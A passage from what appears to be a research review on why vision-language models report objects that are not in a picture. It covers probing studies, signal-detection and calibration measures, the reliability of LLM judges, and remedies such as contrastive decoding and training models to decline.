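Hong and Quan compared two model families and found that the total share of made-up answers rose with size in Llama 3.2, from 46 to 76 percent. In Qwen2.5-VL it fell from 46 to 40 percent for black pictures and from 68 to 9 percent for noise. Their conclusion that larger models of the same generation make up answers more often therefore fits the totals only for Llama. Visual sycophancy rose in both families, from 34 to 48 percent in Llama and from 26 to 40 percent in Qwen2.5-VL. The increase in Qwen2.5-VL occurred because far fewer cases counted as language shortcuts. Ahmed and colleagues also found that unsupported answers fell with size in Qwen2.5-VL, from 45 percent at 7B to 39 percent at 32B and 28 percent at 72B.

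Another weakness of the comparison is that Hong and Quan ran the largest model in each family in a compressed 4-bit form. The difference between generations is much clearer. Hong and Quan suspect that Qwen3-VL refuses more often because of changes in its later training, but their data can't separate these changes from other differences between the generations.

### A signal that the answer doesn't follow

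A probe can detect information in a model that has no effect on the model's answer. Hong and Quan cite 2026 work by Zhang in which probes recovered the right answer from the middle layers in many cases where the model answered wrongly, but replacing those internal states did not change the output. To find out whether a signal influences the answer, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answer changes.

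Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, tested models for false warnings about construction sites. Zhou made 355 pairs of pictures by pasting the same worker near an excavator in one and far from it in the other. The models had to answer "hazard" or "safe". Unlike noise, these pictures are clear, but a warning about a distant worker still claims a danger that the picture doesn't support. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "hazard" for 74 percent of the safe pictures, and InternVL3.5-8B did so for all of them.

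Both models had information about the distance. When given one near and one far picture at random, a probe ranked the near one as closer 82 percent of the time in Qwen and 91 percent in InternVL. The models' own hazard scores ranked the near picture higher only 68 and 63 percent of the time. Zhou describes the score as

score = b + Δ·r + random variation

where r is 1 for a near worker and 0 for a far one, and a score above zero means "hazard". For Qwen, b was 0.68 and Δ was 0.62, so a typical safe picture was already on the hazard side. For InternVL, b was 8.03 and Δ only 1.03. In terms of signal detection, Qwen's 85 percent hits and 74 percent false alarms give a d′ of about 0.4 and a criterion of about −0.8. Its answers separated near from far workers poorly and leaned strongly towards "hazard".

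Qwen's tendency to warn came mainly from seeing a worker and an excavator in the same picture. When Zhou removed the worker, Qwen's warnings fell from 76 to 11 percent. Adding a distant worker raised its hazard score 2.4 times as much as moving that worker close to the excavator.

Zhou then swapped internal states between the near and far pictures of each pair, at the last position of the prompt. Doing this in the late layers of Qwen's language model reversed the difference between the two scores, so the states there influence the decision. But Zhou found no attention heads or neurons whose removal selectively stopped the false warnings. The bias toward warning seems to be spread across the model.

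Zhou concludes that better perception is unlikely to help, which goes further than the evidence supports. On 140 unedited photographs, Qwen judged only 11 percent of the safe scenes to be safe, and the distance probe did little better than chance. The experiment doesn't show whether the probe failed because it was trained on edited pictures or because Qwen encodes distance poorly in real scenes.

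### Invented pictures or educated guesses?

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that models answer without visual evidence in two ways. In one, which they call "textual biases", the model answers from the words alone. In the other, "spurious images", it forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answers as if it had seen it. Since both can produce the same answers, the researchers examined the internals of Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

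The researchers asked each question with and without its picture. They labelled the response to the real picture a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the picture, and not a mirage if the model said it couldn't answer without the picture. They also rephrased each question four times, which let them compare mirages and non-mirages for the same picture and nearly the same question.

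The labels are rough. A model that reads the picture correctly but would also have guessed right without it gets the mirage label.

On these matched examples, linear probes predicted the label with 57 to 75 percent accuracy, where chance is 50 percent. A classifier given only the words of the responses reached 45 to 67 percent, so the internal states added some information, but not much.

Another probe, which used the difference between the model's internal states with and without the picture, reached 71 to 97 percent. However, the researchers had based the labels on whether the model's responses with and without the picture were alike, and the probe had access to internal states averaged over the words of those responses. It could therefore have succeeded by detecting that one of the responses was a refusal.

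The case for two mechanisms comes from comparing benchmarks. The probes usually worked best on radiology questions. Among the radiology questions that produced mirages, GPT-5 mini classified 98 percent as needing the picture, compared with 58 and 50 percent on two broader benchmarks. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that radiology questions contain too little information to answer from the text alone, so the model has to invent a picture.

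Many radiology questions need only a yes or no, and a model can answer those by default without inventing anything. Ben-Levi and colleagues trained separate probes on questions from the other benchmarks, one set that needed a picture and one that didn't, but the probes did not improve. The researchers also found no sign of mirages in the vision encoder or the projector, so any evidence that models invent pictures would have to come from the language model. They call the two mechanisms a hypothesis and say that only interventions on the internal states could confirm it.

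### False patterns without any pictures

Language models also report patterns that aren't there in tasks without pictures. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) gave five models the start of a number series, such as 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, and asked them to explain its regularity in one sentence. For a random series, an answer counted as correct if it stated a rule that fitted the numbers or said that they were random.

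All five models correctly explained every series with a constant difference. On 100 random series, they were right only 27 percent of the time on average. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did best at 52 percent, GPT-4.1 was right 8 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 was never right.

The instruction to explain "the regularity" presupposes that there is one, just as "What is the person doing?" presupposes a person. Ishikawa and colleagues did not report asking the models whether the series had a regularity, so the presupposition may account for many of the errors. The models received the exact numbers as text, so poor vision can't explain any of the errors.

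*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models with people on tasks adapted from Whitson and Galinsky. In one task, participants read 18 good and 8 bad things about members of a large community, and 9 good and 4 bad things about members of a small one, so the proportions were the same. They then chose a teammate from either community. A second task used two companies in the same way. In a third, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly two events were connected when the evidence was ambiguous.

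| | People | Average of nine models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the small community | 46% | 15% | 12% |
| Chose the small company | 40% | 31% | 43% |
| Rated connection between events | 4.3 | 5.4 | 6.2 |

Choosing the larger community can be reasonable, although Mai and colleagues treat anything significantly below 50 percent in the first two tasks as a false pattern. If a reader initially considers every proportion of good behaviour equally likely for each community, the expected proportion after reading the statements is (good + 1) / (total + 2). This is 67.9 percent for the large community and 66.7 percent for the small one, so a careful reader who had to choose could pick the large community every time.

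A control experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers removed two good statements about the large community, which made the small one slightly better by the same calculation. The four models still chose the small community only 22 to 35 percent of the time. But its advantage was tiny, and the models may have preferred the community they had more information about.

The ratings of whether events were connected are easier to interpret. The same four models gave average ratings of about 2.6 when the order of events was evidence against a connection, and 6.6 to 7.0 when records confirmed one. The models therefore responded to evidence, but when it was ambiguous, their ratings leaned toward a connection, at between 4.6 and 6.2. Asking models to reason step by step brought their ratings closer to people's, but the average was still 11 percent higher.

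### Weak encoding, language priors or a reward for answering

Weak encoding can't explain most made-up answers about black pictures, since the probes could tell them from photographs almost perfectly. It better explains made-up answers about pictures that have content but don't fit the question. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a probe by Ahmed and colleagues ranked a valid picture above a blank or wrong one 83 percent of the time at best. They then trained the model's projector to separate right from wrong pictures, and the probe improved to 91 percent. But encoding the mismatch more clearly was not enough to make the model mention it. Without training to decline, the model's unsupported answers rose from 45 to 73 percent.

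Language priors explain what models make up better than whether they answer at all. A prior can make "walking" the most likely answer to a question about what a person is doing, but it doesn't prevent a model from replying that there is no person. The Qwen3-VL models must also have learned which answers usually go with which questions, yet they refused almost every time in Hong and Quan's test.

Training that rewards answering would explain why some models answer when others refuse. Hong and Quan may have found evidence for this by accident when they tried to reduce Qwen2.5-VL-7B's made-up answers. They trained the model to prefer the responses it had given to real photographs over those it had given to black pictures, but its rate of made-up answers about black pictures rose from 46 to 99.7 percent.

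The researchers suggest that the model memorised the preferred text without learning to use the picture. But they had selected the training examples with their old rule, which wrongly counted refusals as made-up answers. In their test data, about 65 percent of the Qwen2.5-VL-7B responses that this rule flagged were refusals. If the training examples were similar, the researchers had mostly trained the model not to refuse.

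These training experiments all used the same 7B model. Hong and Quan had to leave out closed models because their measurements require the full set of next-token probabilities. So neither their diagnosis nor the training results show why a leading closed model answers instead of saying that nothing is there.

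## How to measure false reports and the confidence behind them

Researchers get little from closed models besides answers, but they can learn a lot from those answers with a careful test. The test below is for false reports of faces. The same steps would work for tumours or road hazards with different pictures.

### Pictures from a clear face to pure noise

The pictures should be new, because a model may remember published ones along with the usual answers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, took the same precaution with text when testing whether language models can tell human writing from AI writing. One set consisted of unpublished chat messages that students wrote for the study.

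Each test picture can be a blend of a face and random noise:

picture = w × face + (1 − w) × noise

As w falls from 1 to 0, the image changes from a clear face to pure noise. Testing values in between shows how much of a face must be present before a model reports one.

The levels of image degradation have to reach the point where the model can no longer see the target. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) asked five small open models to identify objects in photographs with added fog. At all five levels of a standard fog effect, which corresponded to a visibility of 55 to 110 metres, accuracy stayed within 5 percentage points of its value on clear pictures. Accuracy fell to about chance only in thicker simulated fog, by the time visibility was down to 4 metres.

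Many systems shrink large images before passing them to the model, which can remove fine-grained noise. Averaging each block of 3 by 3 pixels into one, for example, cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a third, so even strong noise may reach the encoder as nearly plain grey. Researchers can avoid this by generating the noise at the model's input size or building it from blobs several pixels wide.

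Every picture also needs controls that lack the face but keep as much of the rest as possible. These can include the shuffled and single-colour versions that Chen and colleagues used to calculate pareidolic selectivity, with the same noise added, as well as a grey picture and no picture at all. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026), models were nearly perfect at confirming real visual illusions but scored well below chance on pictures altered to remove the illusion. Without the altered pictures, the models' habit of answering yes would have looked like an ability to recognise illusions.

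Pictures made from the same photograph are not independent. Forty blends of five faces test a model on only five faces, so the margin of error should come from resampling whole faces, each with all its blends, rather than single pictures. Laubrock resampled this way with texts that shared a source. Zhang and Wang (2026) had a similar problem in *GeoContext*, where they asked models whether a photograph came from a stated place, and they chose to add places rather than take more photographs of each one.

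### Two questions and an inquiry

For each picture, the researchers can proceed as follows:

1. Ask "What does this look like?", which invites a resemblance report.
2. In a new conversation, ask "What is actually there?", which invites a presence claim.
3. In further new conversations, ask for a yes or no with a neutral wording ("Is there a face in this picture?"), a leading one ("There is a face in this picture, isn't there?") and a reversed one ("Is this picture free of faces?").
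4. Whenever the model reports a face, continue that conversation by asking where it is and what makes it look like a face.
5. Repeat each question several times, and also in several paraphrases.
6. Give the same pictures and questions to a group of people.

Asking an open question about what is in the image avoids suggesting a face, but someone has to interpret the answers. A yes/no question about whether there is a face gives answers that are easy to count, but it mentions a face. Using both shows whether that mention changes the model's answers.

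Researchers can check the location the model gives in the step 4 inquiry. If a real face fills a tenth of the picture, random pointing will land on it a tenth of the time, and a model that detects the face should do much better. If the model reports a face in pure noise, researchers can crop the place it points to and ask people whether it looks like a face. The model's reasons are weaker evidence because, as with the inkblots, it can make them up after answering. Asking "Where is it?" presupposes a face, so the answer shouldn't change the score for the earlier question.

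Repeating a test shows how much a model's answers vary when nothing has changed, as Kimi-K3's did in the driving simulator. Repeated runs can also be used to compare a model's answers with and without the picture, as Asadi and colleagues suggest. If the spread of answers is much the same, the answers don't depend on the picture.

The human group should get the same question wording as the model, the same information about how common faces are, and enough time to answer. People who work through 40 pictures learn that faces are rare, while a model starts afresh in every conversation. Researchers could tell both groups that one picture in five contains a face, but models may not use this information as people do. In Laubrock's experiments with texts, most models with assistant training shifted their answers more than a stated base rate justified, while models without that training shifted theirs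 less.

### A worked example with 40 pictures

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model sees 8 pictures with a face and 32 without, the same mix as in the noise part of the Pareidolia Test. With a neutral prompt, it reports a face in all 8 and in 16 of the 32. With a stricter prompt, to answer yes only if it is certain, it reports a face in 5 of the 8 and 3 of the 32.

A hit rate of 8 out of 8 needs the log-linear correction, which replaces the rate x/n, for x yes answers to n pictures, with

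(x + 0.5) / (n + 1)

| | Neutral prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 8) | 8 | 5 |
| False alarms (of 32) | 16 | 3 |
| Corrected hit rate H | 8.5/9 = 0.944 | 5.5/9 = 0.611 |
| Corrected false alarm rate F | 16.5/33 = 0.500 | 3.5/33 = 0.106 |
| z(H) | 1.59 | 0.28 |
| z(F) | 0.00 | −1.25 |
| d′ = z(H) − z(F) | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] | −0.8 | +0.5 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 85% |

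The stricter prompt moved the criterion by 1.3 and d′ by less than 0.1. The model became much more reluctant to say yes, but its ability to tell the two kinds of picture apart hardly changed. Accuracy still rose from 60 to 85 percent because most of the pictures contained no face. A model that never reported a face would be right 80 percent of the time.

With only 8 faces, d′ is a rough estimate. One more hit under the stricter prompt would have raised it from 1.5 to 1.8, and one fewer would have lowered it to 1.2, so the example doesn't rule out a moderate change in sensitivity.

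The perfect hit rate under the neutral prompt also makes d′ depend on the correction. If the model had reported 80 of 80 faces, with the same false alarm rate, its d′ would have been 2.5 instead of 1.6. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that when all models have nearly perfect hit rates, differences in their d′ reflect only their false alarms. Including faint faces helps, because models will miss some of them.

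*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) measures the lean towards yes more simply, as the share of questions the model answers with yes minus the share for which yes is correct. In the example, this gives 60 − 20 = 40 percentage points for the neutral prompt and 20 − 20 = 0 for the stricter one, where 3 missed faces cancel out 3 false alarms. The result depends on how many of the pictures contain a face, whereas c uses only the two rates.

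A model can have a positive c without being too cautious. If only a fifth of the pictures contain a face, the best c for an observer with a d′ of 1.5 is ln(0.8/0.2)/1.5, or about 0.9. Even with the stricter prompt, the model's c was below that value, which means it was more biased towards saying yes.

The criterion, c, isn't directly comparable across tests. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a criterion calculated from yes/no labels depends on each test's mix of examples. When Rayeed and colleagues asked models whether two photographs showed the same animal, c was negative for 17 of 18 models and became more negative as the pairs got harder. Researchers should therefore report c separately for each level of difficulty.

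A model may also prefer the word "no" whatever the question is. Dong and colleagues separated this preference from real reluctance by reversing the question. They asked language models whether using a tool was a wise choice, and then whether it was a mistake. For faces, "no" to "Is this picture free of faces?" counts as reporting a face. If t is the reluctance to report a face and b the preference for "no", then

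c for the ordinary question = t + b

c for the reversed question = t − b

If the two values were +0.5 and −0.3, t would be 0.1 and b would be 0.4, so most of the apparent caution would come from a preference for one word. Dong and colleagues found a strong preference for one word in 4 of 16 models. The other 12 were still reluctant to act after the correction.

A bias towards answering yes can't explain a negative d′, which means that a model says yes more often when the target is absent than when it is present. Rayeed and colleagues found that 17 of the 18 models they tested had a negative d′ on the hardest pairs, as low as −0.93. In these pairs, different animals looked alike and photographs of the same animal looked different. The models apparently judged by overall resemblance, which led to the wrong answer. CLIP similarly tends to call shuffled faces human more often than intact ones.

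### Four measures of confidence

A confident false report is more dangerous than a hesitant one, so the test should also record how sure the model appears to be. Researchers use four measures:

- Stated confidence is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is.
- Answer probability is the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, which only some models disclose.
- Agreement is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer.
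- Hedging is the use of words such as "possibly" or "I can't be sure".

A measure is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of all the answers with 80 percent confidence, for example, 80 percent should be correct. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps:

error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

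A model can have a low calibration error even if its stated confidence doesn't help identify its wrong answers. If it is right 90 percent of the time and always states 90 percent confidence, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Researchers use the AUROC to measure how well confidence separates the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

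Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, had Qwen2-VL-2B identify dishes in 100 photographs, each in its original form and in 18 degraded versions. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 87 and 90 percent throughout, even when darkness cut its accuracy from 99 to 22 percent.

The same model's answer probability was more useful than its stated confidence. In strong glare, where the model got about 13 dishes wrong, the AUROC was 0.91 for answer probability and 0.69 for stated confidence. The figures for clear pictures are based on a single wrong answer, so the wider gap there, 0.92 against 0.49, is weak evidence. Neither measure worked well in the darkest pictures.

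Fauzan and Surya found the same weakness in the thickest fog, where the models had to choose from four options and could only guess:

| Visibility 2 metres | Correct | Answer probability | Stated confidence | Chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% | 64% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 24% | 68% | 93% | 100% | 99% |
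| Gemma 4 E2B | 29% | 79% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31% | 84% | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 25% | 38% | none given | 100% | 100% |

Qwen3-VL-2B's answer probability separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.98 in light fog and 0.53 in the thickest fog. No measure could have done much better in the thickest fog, because the correct answers were lucky guesses. But the model's confidence there was too high, at 81 percent when it should have been about 25 percent. When instructed to give a low number if the image was unclear, Qwen3-VL-2B still stated 96 percent on average.

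The last two columns come from separate runs that added an option to decline. Most models used it even though they were highly confident when forced to choose. However, Qwen3-VL-2B's use of the option depended on its wording, and SmolVLM2 chose the first wording for 96 percent of the clear pictures too. In yes/no questions about the same foggy pictures, the other four models almost never declined. A test that offers only one way to express doubt can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how much doubt a model would express.

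Larger models can be overconfident too. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on damaged pictures. As one picture became more blurred, Claude's answer changed from a bridge in Kyoto to Lake Como. Its stated confidence fell but remained too high. Zhang and Wang asked their five models to decide whether a photograph came from within 150 metres of a stated place. None reached a d′ of 1. When the models accepted a false claim, they stated at least 80 percent confidence in 84 percent of cases.

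Removing the picture can also make calibration worse. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found that calibration error rose from 0.09 to 0.25 when a detailed written description replaced the picture.

Confidence ratings can still contain information that yes/no answers lack. In a pilot study by Laubrock, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised at most 16 percent of AI-written chat messages as AI. Yet its ratings placed an AI message above a human one 69 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the prompt. After the test, researchers can try different criteria by changing how high a rating must be to count as a yes.

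*VL-Calibration* (2026) trains models to state one confidence, v, for what they see and another, r, for their reasoning. The overall confidence is 2vr/(v + r), so a model that states 20 percent for what it sees and 90 percent for its reasoning has an overall confidence of 33 percent. This method should work well on images of random noise, where the model's reasoning may be sound but the image contains nothing to identify.

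However, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, found that these confidence numbers may depend little on the model's own description of the picture. When they swapped that description for a different one, a 4B model trained this way gave nearly the same confidence in 82 to 90 percent of comparisons, up from about 40 percent before the training. Calibration error doesn't reveal this, since it only compares confidence with accuracy.

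Agreement across runs can hide bias in a prompt's wording, because every run repeats it. Qwen2-VL labelled every colour patch human under one prompt and none under another, so repeats of either prompt would have agreed perfectly. *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties* (Liu, Wang and He, 2025) compared ten repeats of one prompt with ten paraphrases in GPT-4o, using the number of different answers to predict errors. Paraphrasing raised the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.73 on one set of 1,000 questions and from 0.58 to 0.61 on another. The gain is modest but requires no extra runs.

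Hedging is the easiest sign of doubt for a user to notice, but it may not match the confidence a model states. Yang and colleagues searched the reasoning of Qwen3-VL-4B for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", and found at least one in 22.5 percent of cases. They measured the confidence the model would state just before each phrase and again after the sentence that followed. The confidence changed by no more than 2 percentage points in 78.5 percent of cases and showed no systematic drop. Rechecking can confirm an answer, so confidence shouldn't always drop. Still, researchers can't use hedging and stated confidence as substitutes for each other.

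### When no answer is correct

Calibration compares a model's confidence with how often its answers are correct, so it requires questions that have a correct answer. For an image of pure noise, the correct answer to "Is there a face in this picture?" is no. "What does this look like?" may have many good answers or none. Because there is no face, the only correct response to "What expression does the face have?" is to reject the question, and any confidence in "a smile" is too high.

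Even a yes/no question can be hard to score. Fauzan and Surya showed four of their models a grey picture with an empty red box and asked whether the box contained particular objects. The models answered no to nearly every question, and the average probability of their answers was between 92 and 100 percent. The researchers scored the answers against the original photograph, so half counted as wrong. But no was the correct answer for the grey picture, so the high confidence was justified.

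When people disagree, the majority answer is a poor substitute for a correct one. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) explains why this makes the usual measure of calibration misleading. Suppose that for each of many face-like objects, 60 percent of people see a human face and 40 percent see an animal's. A model that gives "human" a probability of 60 percent matches people exactly. Scored against the majority, though, it is right every time with only 60 percent confidence, so it looks badly underconfident.

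Baan and colleagues instead compare a model's probabilities with how often people choose each answer, how the answers rank, and how much people disagree. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) also argues for using the full spread of human answers. For resemblance reports, the human group in the test can supply that spread if enough people judge each picture.

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

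H = −sum over answers of p × log₂ p

It doesn't show whether the model is torn between good answers or between good and bad ones. Imagine two models looking at the duck-rabbit. One gives duck and rabbit 45 percent each and horse 10 percent, while the other gives duck and horse 45 percent each and rabbit 10 percent. Both have an entropy of 1.37 bits. Liu and colleagues split the total into two parts:

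H = doubt between correct and wrong answers + P(correct) × doubt among the correct answers

This is 0.47 + 0.90 bits for the first model and 0.99 + 0.38 bits for the second. The second model is therefore much less certain of giving an acceptable answer. Researchers can't make this split for "What does this look like?" asked about noise until they decide which answers are acceptable.

Models with low entropy can also make many false reports. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) measured the entropy of six models over five categories of face in an early version (March 2026) of *When Visual Evidence is Ambiguous*, their study of face-like objects. LLaVA-1.5 had very low entropy and called non-human faces human more often than any other model. RetinaFace and the object detector YOLOv8 also had low entropy, but they rarely reported a person. The ViT had the highest entropy and rarely answered "human",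 while CLIP had moderate entropy and often did.

Some of this pattern follows from how the models work. RetinaFace can only report human faces, so its entropy over the five categories is zero whenever it responds. Chen and colleagues describe the ViT's uncertainty as a form of abstention, although the model assigned a category to every face-like region. LLaVA-1.5 supports their warning about low uncertainty, since it was both certain and strongly biased. The evidence that high uncertainty protects against bias is much weaker, because it comes from the ViT alone.

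### Judges that score the answers

In large studies, another language model usually judges the answers to the open questions. A judge that reads only the answer can check whether it expresses doubt, but not whether it describes the picture. Ahmed and colleagues therefore also gave a judge, GPT-5.5, a caption of the picture that the model had received and told it whether this was the right picture, a wrong one or a blank. If a model received the wrong picture and described it accurately, the judge no longer counted the answer as a mirage.

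The choice of judge had a large effect on the measured mirage rates. On questions with a blank or wrong picture, the ten untuned models had rates of 45 to 88 percent with this judge and 70 to 98 percent with one that read only the answers.

Two people then labelled 420 answers without knowing which version of the model had given them or what the judges had decided. A third person settled their disagreements. The first row of the table uses Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

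| | Judge told what the picture showed | Judge that read only the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people (kappa) | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Mirages that it caught | 96% | 96% |
| Its mirage verdicts that people agreed with | 60% | 48% |

Both judges caught nearly all the mirages but also flagged many acceptable answers. For every 100 answers that the better judge flagged, people would have found only about 63 mirages.

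A judge is itself an observer with hits and false alarms, so researchers can correct for its errors. If it catches a share R of the real mirages and wrongly flags a share f of the other answers, then

reported rate = R × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (R − f)

For example, if R is 0.95, f is 0.10 and the judge's measured rate is 30 percent, the true rate is about 24 percent. The correction works only if R and f stay the same. A new prompt that makes a model hedge more could change both, so people should check a sample of answers from every condition.

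Human labels can also be unreliable. The two labelers disagreed on 46 of 140 answers about wrong pictures of the same general kind, such as a different chest X-ray, but on only 13 of 140 about blank images. Blank and noise images are therefore easier to score reliably, and easier to make.

A judge that looks at the picture can make the same error the test is meant to detect. If the judge and the model both report a face in the same noise, the judge will mark the false report as correct. Giving the judge captions instead doesn't solve this if a model writes them, as Qwen3-VL-32B did for Ahmed and colleagues. When their judge received the pictures instead of the captions, 98 percent of its verdicts on answers to blank and wrong pictures stayed the same. The captions evidently left out little that affected its verdicts, but a judge and a caption writer could still make the same mistake. Researchers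 who make their own pictures can avoid the problem by giving the judge a description of what they put in them, such as "random noise, no face".

The judge can also read too much into the answer, for example by treating "it looks like a face" as a claim that a face is there. It should therefore record separately the object named, whether the object is described as present or only as a resemblance, any hedging, and the stated location. Aya-Vision's answer about unclear opacities would then count as both a hedge and a presence claim. For resemblance reports, the human group's answers can serve the same purpose as form-quality tables do for inkblots. The judge also shouldn't know which model gave an answer or what the researchers expect to find, because human scorers with such expectations saw links that weren't there.

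## Ways to reduce false reports, and their costs

A model that declines every question makes no false reports, but it is useless. Any test of a remedy therefore also has to measure false abstention, or how often the model declines when the picture does support an answer. Researchers have mostly tested the remedies on ordinary photographs, black pictures or pictures that don't match the question, and rarely on noise or on objects that look like a face.

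### Changing the prompt and the answer format

The easiest remedy is to tell the model that it may decline to answer. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 500 questions, each asked with its valid picture, a black one and two wrong ones. The mirage rate, here the share of black and wrong pictures that got an unsupported answer, fell from 45 to 7 percent, but false abstention on valid pictures rose from 2 to 38 percent. When the model first had to judge whether the picture supported the question, the mirage rate fell to 1 percent, but the model rejected 71 percent of the valid pictures.

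These prompts seem to have changed the model's criterion rather than its sensitivity. If an answer to a valid picture counts as a hit and a mirage as a false alarm, d′ was about 2.3 without the prompts and 1.8 with either one. The estimate is rough because a reply that accurately describes a wrong picture doesn't count as a mirage.

When a model chooses from a list, the list needs an "other" option that describes something a picture can show, such as a texture. CLIP's answers to shuffled faces illustrated this. An option to decline also needs to be tested on clear pictures, because SmolVLM2 chose to decline for nearly all the clear photographs in the fog study.

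Developers can also ask the model for two separate fields, one for what the picture looks like and one for what is actually there. For the patch of wood grain, a good answer would be "a smiling face" in one field and "wood" in the other, and a program that counts people would read only the field for what is there. The Pareidolia Test makes the same distinction with a follow-up question, but whether this reduces models' false reports appears to be untested. Separate fields wouldn't help a model like Qwen2-VL, which described a person in a room when shown plain colours. Naming a face in one field could also make the model more likely to report one in the next, so developers should try both orders.

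### Subtracting what the model would say anyway

Other methods change how the model picks each word. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, proposed running the model twice, once on the picture and once on a copy with added noise. With the noisy copy, the model has to rely more on its language prior. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) subtracts part of that result:

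new score = (1 + α) × score with the picture − α × score with the noisy copy

The scores are the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the correction. One of the examples is a picture of a black banana. As the noise increases, "black" becomes less probable and the model favours the usual colours, yellow and green. With invented scores and α = 1, the calculation looks like this:

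| | Picture | Noisy copy | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow" | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2 × 2.0 − 2.2 = 1.8 |
| "black" | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2 × 1.8 − 0.5 = 3.1 |

If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "black" rises from 45 to 79 percent. To keep the subtraction from promoting nonsense, VCD excludes words that had less than a tenth of the top word's probability before the subtraction.

The correction helps only if adding noise to the image lowers the score of the right word more than that of the wrong one. It is therefore a poor remedy for false reports about images of pure noise. Adding noise to such an image produces another image of pure noise, so each word should score nearly the same with either image, and the formula returns roughly the original score. Leng and colleagues developed the method for ordinary photographs, and their benchmarks don't test it on pure noise.

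Later studies found problems even with ordinary photographs. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had models identify the object in a photograph from five options. VCD lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 71.1 to 69.2 percent, and to 63.3 percent when they tripled α. The subtraction favoured the correct object in only 42 percent of questions. In a separate yes/no test, VCD raised hits from 74 to 77 percent and false alarms from 8 to 10 percent, so it mainly made the model say yes more often.

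Two related methods, SID and AvisC, did better. They create their comparison by changing how the model uses visual tokens, without adding noise to the picture. SID raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy to 81.5 percent and AvisC raised it to 83.1 percent. Both improved accuracy in all eight combinations of model and question format.

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the gains reported earlier. Leng and colleagues had compared VCD with a model that draws each word at random according to its probability, but always taking the most likely word works better than either. LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned an absent object in 57.4 percent of its captions with random draws, 57.2 percent with VCD and 50.0 percent with the most likely word. Replacing VCD's subtraction with random numbers of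 similar size gave 51.4 percent.

They also found that when LLaVA-1.5-7B had wrongly answered yes to a yes/no question, VCD pushed the answer further towards yes in 96.5 percent of cases. Adding the same constant to every question's score gave higher accuracy than VCD, SID or a third contrastive method. Yin, Si and Wang had already argued in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) that contrastive decoding's gains on such questions were misleading.

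The two 2026 studies disagree about SID. Chen, Li and colleagues also drew answers at random, so some of the gains they found might disappear when compared with the most likely answer. Taking the most likely word makes sense to try first because it needs no extra computation. Decoding methods that run the model again can double or triple the time an answer takes, according to *NoiseBoost* (2024).

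### Training a model to decline

*NoiseBoost* adds noise to the visual tokens during training and keeps the correct answer as the target. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on a test of whether objects are present in a picture from 87.2 to 88.4. The evaluation used ordinary pictures. Such training rewards a model for giving the same answer when the visual evidence gets worse, which could be the wrong behavior for a picture that contains only noise.

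TIDE, the method of Ahmed and colleagues, teaches a model when not to answer. It has two stages:

1. The contrast stage trains only the projector, which produces the visual tokens. Each question comes with five candidates: the right picture, a wrong one of the same general kind, a wrong one of a different kind, and the right pictures for two other questions. The cosine similarity between the question and candidate k is sₖ, and s₀ belongs to the right picture. Training lowers

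   loss = −log { exp(s₀/0.2) / [exp(s₀/0.2) + exp(s₁/0.2) + … + exp(s₄/0.2)] }

If the right picture has a similarity of 0.5 and the other four have 0.3, the fraction in braces is 40 percent, compared with 20 percent if all five similarities are equal.

2. The decline stage trains a small set of added weights in the language model. It uses 3,000 questions, each with four pictures. With the valid picture, the target is the correct answer. With a black picture, it is "I can't answer this question from this image because it is blank." With either kind of wrong picture, the target says that the image doesn't show what the question is about.

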